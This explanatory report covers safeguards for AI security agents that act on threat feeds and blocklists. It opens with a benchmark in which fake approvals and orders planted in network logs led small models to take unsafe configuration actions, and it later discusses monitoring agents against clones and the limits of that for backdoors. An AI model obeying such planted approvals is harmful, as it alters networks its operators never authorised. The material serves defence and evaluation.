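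In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) looked for a defence that leaves the agent able to act. They gave three small models a network problem, a log or message about it, and six tools, one of which changed the network's configuration. In 80 scenarios, the log or message contained an attack. Without a defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 67.5% of cases when the attack was an obvious order, and in 97.5% when it was a plausible claim, such as a fake approval from a manager. The success of obvious orders against these small models is another sign that resistance to such orders depends on the model.

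| Defence | Unsafe actions | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the instructions | 25.6% | 100% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second check by the same model, without the untrusted text | 10.0% | Not tested |
| No configuration changes allowed | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 100% |

The results for warnings and markers varied widely between models. With markers around the untrusted text, Llama 3.1 8B chose an unsafe action in 1.25% of cases and Qwen 2.5 7B in 48.75%. An organisation that switches models therefore has to test these defences again.

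The check against approval records is an ordinary program that allows a configuration change only if a separate system contains an approval for that exact change, on that device, at that time. A claim of approval in a log has no effect. No unsafe actions occurred in 240 attempts, which puts the true rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence for attacks like these. This result follows largely from the design, since none of the attack scenarios had a matching approval and the attacker couldn't alter the records. Shayoni and colleagues state that the check would fail if someone forged a record.

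A filtering agent could use this check for planned firewall changes. It would help little with a suspicious message that arrived a second ago, because nobody has had time to approve or forbid its release.

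## Which safeguards make more trust justified, and what do they cost?

In Taddeo and colleagues' terms, safeguards can make an agent more trustworthy in two ways. Checks on the data make it more likely to behave as expected, and limits on its actions reduce the harm when it doesn't. Almost every safeguard costs money or reduces speed or coverage, and some popular ones would have made no difference to the outages described earlier.

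### At the source

A digital signature is a code that a supplier calculates from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the key's holder and that nobody has changed it since. This stops impostors from sending a fake feed and anyone from altering a real one on the way. It doesn't catch errors that the supplier made before signing. Cloudflare's oversized file came from Cloudflare's own database, and the Google Drive report came from an authorised user, so signatures would not have helped in either case. Signing takes few resources, but a customer with an outdated key will reject a good feed.

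Signatures also help if a list's domain gets a new owner, as happened to an abandoned blocklist that Levine mentions. A customer who stored the old operator's public key before the change can reject the new owner's data, because the new owner can't sign it with the matching secret key. Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to keep a closed list's domain registered indefinitely, so that it doesn't become a "booby trap".

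A full provenance record shows who first made a report and who passed it on. An agent could then count original reports instead of feeds, so three feeds that copied one report would count once. In the earlier example, this would lower the agent's estimate from 99.98% to the correct 45%. Secrecy is the main obstacle. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that operators keep a record of the evidence behind every listing, preferably in public, but let operators withhold details that would reveal a spam trap (an address that exists only to catch spammers). Companies that sell threat data also have a commercial reason to hide where they get it.

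Suppliers can attach a confidence grade, the date of the last sighting and an expected lifetime to each indicator. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, a guide from the internet standards body IETF, recommends using such details to decide whether to log, monitor or block a match. It also advises customers to consider their confidence in each feed before letting software load its entries automatically.

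A grade can't be more reliable than the evidence behind it. The guide gives the example of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defences that attackers also use. Defenders can recognise the servers that control it by how they answer certain requests. An accuser can forge traffic from a victim's address, but can't easily make the victim's server answer like a Cobalt Strike server, so an entry based on this test deserves more confidence than one based on a complaint. Even a correct entry isn't always enough reason to block a control server, because the server may be a hacked machine that is still used for legitimate work.

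Lewis and Sergeant say that most blocklist entries should also expire automatically, as they have seen error rates on some automated lists rise as the last detection gets older. The drawback is that some attackers come back. Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu measured this in *BLAG* on 157 public blocklists during 11 months of 2016. On average, 29.3% of the addresses reappeared on the same list after removal, and about 91% of these returns came within 30 days. An extra month on the list would have covered most of the returns, but it would also have prolonged the block on every address that never came back. A list that detects abuse within minutes can use short expiry times because it soon relists anyone who starts again.

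Checking the two test addresses that Levine requires, 127.0.0.2 and 127.0.0.1, probably gives the most benefit for the effort of all these measures, as long as the mail server stops using a list that gives a wrong answer for either. The *dnslists* code in Exim, a mail server program, has a simpler check that logs and discards any answer outside 127.0.0.0/8, the range blocklists use for replies. The table compares what the two checks would catch.

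| Fault | Test entries | Range check |
|---|---|---|
| List is empty or no longer answers | Caught | Missed |
| Closed list answers 127.0.0.2 for everyone | Caught | Missed |
| Expired domain returns a web server's address | Caught | Caught |
| Operator returns an error code such as 127.255.255.254 | Caught if the code also replaces the test answers | Missed |
| One wrong entry in a working list | Missed | Missed |

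Monitoring a list with two queries an hour takes almost no resources, and would have limited a failure like SpamCop's to about an hour instead of a day. Yet Lewis and Sergeant write that tens of thousands of sites use the popular lists and few monitor them well.

### On arrival

Cloudflare's software checked the size of the bad file in November 2025, but crashed when the file was too long. A check is therefore useful only if someone has also decided what the software should do with data that fails it.

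Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published after the company's second outage that winter, identifies two better responses. The bot module could have fallen back on validated default settings, at worst losing some fine-tuning. Failing that, the proxy could have let traffic pass without the module. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. The module now keeps the previous file if it can't read a new one, which the company calls "fail stale", and fails open only if it has no previous file. Every service must also check that its inputs are in the expected state. AI reviewers flag code that may break this rule, and a person then looks at it.

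A size limit catches only gross errors. An agent can also compare each new version of a feed with the last one and hold back the new one if too much has changed. This would have caught the Cloudflare file, whose number of rows more than doubled. It would not have caught the attacker who planted 100 chosen addresses, because feed A matched 8,950 addresses in the earlier example, and 100 more would be a change of about 1%. The check can also hold back an update the customer needs, since an accurate feed may double in an hour when a new botnet appears.

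An allowlist prevents chosen addresses from being blocked, whatever the feed contains. Lewis and Sergeant mention a popular automated list that permanently excludes reserved addresses. An allowlist can't protect a domain that nobody has added, as in the case of Google Drive, and it can help criminals who send attacks through well-known platforms. This second problem is smaller if an entry only prevents automatic blocking of the address and the agent still checks each message.

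Keeping the last good version only helps if somebody knows which version was good. If an attacker poisoned the feed three weeks ago, yesterday's copy is poisoned too. An old copy also keeps blocking people whom the supplier has since removed from the list. A customer should set a maximum age, after which the agent stops using the stored copy and requests help.

### Fast updates and careful checks

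Gradual rollout limits how many people a bad update can reach. Cloudflare already released new software this way, first to its employees, then to free customers, and then to a growing share of the rest. The team responsible for each service defines in advance what counts as failure, and the system automatically restores the old version if the update fails. Configuration files were not released in stages and could reach 90% of the company's servers within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that this speed is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary", and now releases most configuration changes in stages too.

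The November outage can illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of releasing files in stages. Cloudflare reports that the first errors in customers' traffic appeared at 11:28 and that a good file was in place at 14:30. That is 182 minutes of disruption, although the errors were intermittent at first and the old proxy didn't crash. A staged release could have sent every new file to 1% of the network for five minutes, to 10% for another five, and then everywhere.

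- At 11:28 the bad file reaches 1% of the network.
- At 11:31 an automated test notices the errors, as it did on the day.
- At 11:32 the system restores the old file on that 1%.

A bad file that reaches 1% of the network for four minutes does as much damage as a complete outage of about 2.4 seconds. But the database would have kept producing a file every five minutes, and most of them would soon have been bad. If each one had reached 1% of the network for four minutes until engineers stopped the process at 14:24, the total would have been equivalent to about 1.4 minutes of complete outage. The system should therefore also stop accepting new files after a failure. Limiting new files to 1% of the network would probably also have helped engineers find the cause sooner, because errors that appear only on machines with the new file don't look like the flood attack that Cloudflare's team suspected.

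In exchange, 90% of the network gets every good file ten minutes later. Suppose an outage like this happens once in six years, which averages about 30 minutes a year, and each new wave of bots does a thousandth as much harm per minute as an outage. The delay then does more harm than it prevents only if those ten minutes matter in more than 3,000 waves a year, or about eight a day. These figures are invented, apart from the outage's length and rough frequency. But even if they favor staged rollout by a factor of ten, it still prevents more harm than it causes if new waves arrive less than once a day.

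The result is different for flood attacks. About 96% of the network-layer floods that Cloudflare recorded ended within ten minutes, so a rule that spent ten minutes in testing would usually arrive too late. Some updates therefore need a fast route, but rushing them can cause outages. In December 2025, Cloudflare was hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, when a change to a security tool broke 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

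A sensible compromise is to restrict what an urgent update may do. For example, an urgent update could add a few hundred blocks that expire after an hour, but could not change a file's format or a threshold. Everything else would go through the stages. Many threat feeds would lose little from another ten minutes of checks, because they already list scanners one to three days after the scanners appear.

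Staged rollout works much better for suppliers than for customers. A firm that receives 1,000 messages a day gets about 3.5 in five minutes, so a five-minute test on 1% of its traffic would probably not include a single message. The firm has to rely on its suppliers to test updates. If those suppliers follow Cloudflare's order, they will use free customers to find the faults that employees didn't run into.

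Staged rollouts also miss errors that don't affect the chosen measurements. Cloudflare's old proxy returned no errors when it gave every visitor a bot score of 0. Monitoring only error pages would have let the file through, but also monitoring the share of blocked visitors might have stopped it. Cloudflare says that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is a reasonable inference from the design, but the company hasn't published a test in which it deliberately sent out a bad file.

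### In the decision

Limiting each source's weight prevents a single bad source from deciding a case. If a filter refuses mail at 5 points and each source can add at most 2, at least three sources have to report a sender before its mail is refused. An attacker who wanted to block a sender would need to get it listed by at least three sources, and a list that suddenly matched everyone could not block mail alone. The same limit should apply to sources that subtract points, or a single poisoned allowlist could let an attack through.

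This safeguard lowers coverage, as in the earlier example with two feeds. The agent also needs independent sources. In the study of bounce messages, about 95% of the domains relied on a single blocklist provider, so most of them would need to find at least one more. Free lists cost little to add but may copy each other, while leading commercial feeds are too expensive for most small firms.

BLAG takes a different approach. It combines many weak lists and removes the entries that are likely to hurt a particular customer:

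1. It gives each address a score for every list. The score is 1 if the address is on the list now, and declines with time after the list drops it.
2. The customer provides the addresses that have recently sent it traffic, minus those that its existing filters refused or quarantined. BLAG treats the remainder as harmless.
3. A program like those that recommend films predicts which other addresses are probably harmless, and BLAG drops them.
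4. BLAG extends the remaining entries to whole blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses, except where a block contains a known or predicted harmless address.

The prediction in step 3 uses a table R with a row for each address, a column for each list, and an extra column that holds a 1 for every address known to be harmless. The program looks for two smaller tables, P and Q, such that R ≈ P × Qᵀ. P describes each address, and Q each list, by the same five hidden traits. Multiplying the two tables fills in the gaps in the extra column. In one illustration, an address scores 0.6 and 0.3 on two lists, much like a known harmless address with 0.7 and 0.4. Its predicted value is 0.84, which is above BLAG's limit of 0.8 for mail, so BLAG drops the address from the blocklist.

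The researchers tested this on mail from June 2016, using 26,000 addresses that had sent spam to public inboxes and 4,000 that had sent wanted mail to 37 volunteers at a university. The table shows how many addresses of each kind each method handled correctly.

| Method | Spam senders blocked | Harmless senders spared |
|---|---|---|
| Best single list | 4.7% | 100% |
| All lists combined, including old entries | 19.4% | 89% |
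| BLAG without neighbouring addresses | 19.3% | 98.7% |
| All lists combined, with neighbouring addresses | 70.4% | 83.8% |
| BLAG with neighbouring addresses | 69.7% | 95% |

Dropping doubtful entries cut the share of harmless senders blocked from 11% to 1.3%, and coverage barely changed. This is the strongest result because its drawbacks are so small. The customer needs a sample of known harmless senders, but one day of traffic gave most of the benefit.

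The extension to neighbouring addresses is harder to justify for everyday use. It blocks another 50.4% of spam senders and another 3.7% of harmless ones. If 1% of a network's million connections are hostile, that means 5,040 more correct blocks and about 36,600 more wrong ones. The extension is then worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than seven times as much harm as a wrong block. If half the connections are hostile, as they might be during a flood, 93% of all BLAG's blocks would be correct. The researchers designed it for such emergencies, when other filters can't recognise an attack or can't keep up with it.

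BLAG's coverage varies a lot between attacks. It identified 56.1% of the machines in the Mirai botnet but only 6.4% of those that flooded one of the internet's central DNS servers. The data is also ten years old, and phone and home internet providers have since put more customers behind shared addresses, so blocking a whole group of neighbouring addresses may now hurt more people. An attacker could also get into the harmless sample by sending ordinary mail for a few days. BLAG would then protect the attacker's address and would not extend blocking to the group of addresses around it in step 4.

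### In the action

An organisation can first run an agent in observe-only mode, in which it logs what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Lewis and Sergeant recommend trial periods and continued monitoring for blocklists. A trial can catch a misspelled list name or a feed that would cut off a major customer.

A longer trial proves more. By the 3/n rule from earlier, a firm needs 30,000 harmless messages without a mistake to show that the agent's rate of wrong blocks is below 0.01%, which takes a month at 1,000 harmless messages a day. During that time, somebody has to check the log and the firm needs another filter. Even a trial without mistakes would not reveal a fault like Cloudflare's, which began with a database change long after the agent had gone into service.

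A cap on blocks limits the damage from such faults. Suppose a mail server receives 1,000 messages an hour, 400 of them spam, and its filter may refuse at most 600. If a blocklist starts matching everyone, the filter reaches the cap after 36 minutes, having refused about 360 harmless messages. Without a cap, it would refuse 14,400 harmless messages in a day.

But an attacker could send 600 obvious spam messages first and the dangerous one afterwards. Once the filter reaches the cap, it should therefore hold further suspicious mail for a person to review instead of delivering it. Counting only refused senders with whom the organisation has exchanged mail before would be better still. A wave of spam from strangers would then not count towards the cap, while a broken list would still reach it quickly. Neither version would stop an attacker who wants to cut off one bank.

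Making blocks temporary reduces H, the harm of a wrong block, even when an attacker has chosen the victim. This lowers the threshold H/(H + L) above which the agent should act, where L is the harm of a missed attack. If a wrong block of one week does as much harm as a missed attack, the threshold is 50%. If the block lasts an hour and the harm is proportional to time, H is 168 times smaller and the threshold falls to 0.6%, so the agent can reasonably act on much weaker evidence. This assumes that an hour is long enough to stop the attack, which may be true of an automated burst but not of a patient intruder. A time limit doesn't make releases safer in the same way, because malware that has run for an hour may already have done its damage.

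### Who may authorise what

Human approval can stop serious mistakes, but people can review only a small number of actions. If an analyst spent two minutes on each of the 8,950 connections that feed A would block, the work would take about 300 hours. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, add that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait at every step. They interviewed 23 experts and propose authorising agents by level, as regulators do with self-driving cars. An agent's freedom to act would depend on how complex the action is and how much harm an error would do, and agents would have to pass stricter tests before taking riskier actions.

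Temporarily stopping a service and permanently wiping a computer would therefore need different permission. Lohn and colleagues don't set the thresholds, and they note that companies, not policymakers, decide how much autonomy their products have. Microsoft's 99% precision target for isolating computers is one such decision. Lohn and colleagues do list specific requirements, including logs of what the agent did and why, enough current information for a supervisor to follow events, and a way to redirect the agent or shut it down. Logs don't prevent mistakes, but people need them to find other decisions that relied on the same bad entry.

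Governments have begun to issue rules of this kind. In May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents in general with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CyberScoop reports that the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions and want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. If the agent decided, an attacker who had misled it could also persuade it that an action is minor. The agencies also recommend login credentials that expire quickly, which limits how long an attacker can use stolen ones.

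The faster containment that CISA called for in December can be compatible with human approval if designers classify actions by how hard they are to undo. An agent could then isolate an office laptop for an hour without approval, but would need approval to isolate a hospital's main server. In an emergency, the person asked to approve an action also needs evidence from outside the agent. In Bono's trial, analysts who read a mistaken "harmless" verdict missed far more attacks than those who didn't, so approval based only on the agent's own report is a weak check.

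### Appeals

People whose traffic an agent has wrongly blocked often know more about the case than anyone else involved. Lewis and Sergeant want blocklist operators to answer removal requests within two days, and within seven at the latest. They also want more than one person to be able to process the requests, and they reject removal fees as close to extortion. An operator must not use its own list to block emails requesting removal.

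For lists that detect abuse quickly, they favour removing an address as soon as someone asks, with no questions asked. The operator limits how often anyone can request removal, and the address goes back on the list if the abuse continues. This makes sense for spam, since a few extra or missing addresses hardly change how well a list works. It is riskier against an attacker who needs a single address for ten minutes. An operator could reduce this risk by leaving a note on the removed address that lets customers hold the sender's mail for review.

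Appeals correct errors one at a time. If a sensor or detection rule misfires, Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to switch it off and delete every entry it produced, even those that are only slightly doubtful. They mention a popular list that did this and then published an explanation. Operators can do this only if they recorded which sensor produced each entry, so provenance is useful for correcting errors as well as for making decisions.

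Two days is still a long time for a company with one mail server. The company also has to find out that a blocklist is the problem, and some blocked senders never do. No one appeals when a filter wrongly releases a message, so an organisation that judges its filter only by appeals will gradually make it more lenient.

### Taddeo's three recommendations

Taddeo and colleagues propose controls for the whole system instead of a single step. First, they want suppliers to build their models in house and to collect, check and store the training data themselves. This removes many opportunities for attackers to tamper with a model through an outside cloud service. It offers little protection against accidents. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike themselves made the files that caused their outages. Applying it to threat data would also reduce coverage, because each supplier sees only part of the internet.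 An agent that refused all outside feeds would miss attacks that others had already reported.

Lohn and colleagues' second recommendation is adversarial training, in which another AI system attacks the agent so that it learns to resist. They acknowledge that the benefit depends on the attacker's sophistication, and want standards to set a minimum. The *Trident* tests support their concern, since agents trained against a scripted attacker did badly against one that adapted. Better attackers cost more to build. Lohn and colleagues also warn that the attacking system could do serious harm if someone stole it.

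The third recommendation is to run a clone of the agent in a controlled environment, test the clone regularly with simulated attacks, and continuously compare the live agent with it. A difference between the two raises an alarm. Taddeo and colleagues let each organisation choose how large a difference to tolerate, because a limit of zero could produce too many alarms to handle. They think a limit of zero may be practical for systems that also follow the other two recommendations.

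Comparing the live agent with a clone can reveal tampering. It can also reveal that hostile traffic has gradually retrained the live agent, provided the clone doesn't learn from the same traffic. But if both read the same poisoned feed, both block the same innocent address and the comparison shows no difference. The comparison also misses a backdoor that was in the model before it was copied. A clone that learns nothing new will also diverge from a live agent that is learning correctly, so a limit of zero difference is hard to maintain for any filter that retrains often.

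The clone would be more useful if it read different data, such as yesterday's copy of each feed or a feed from another supplier. An organisation could then compare the two agents' decisions on the same traffic, and every difference would come from a change in the data or a disagreement between suppliers. If a feed update blocked a domain that hundreds of employees use, such as Google Drive, the comparison would show this before the block took effect, as long as the live agent waited for the result. This version needs about twice the computing power and someone to examine the differences. It would still miss an error that both suppliers had copied from the same place.
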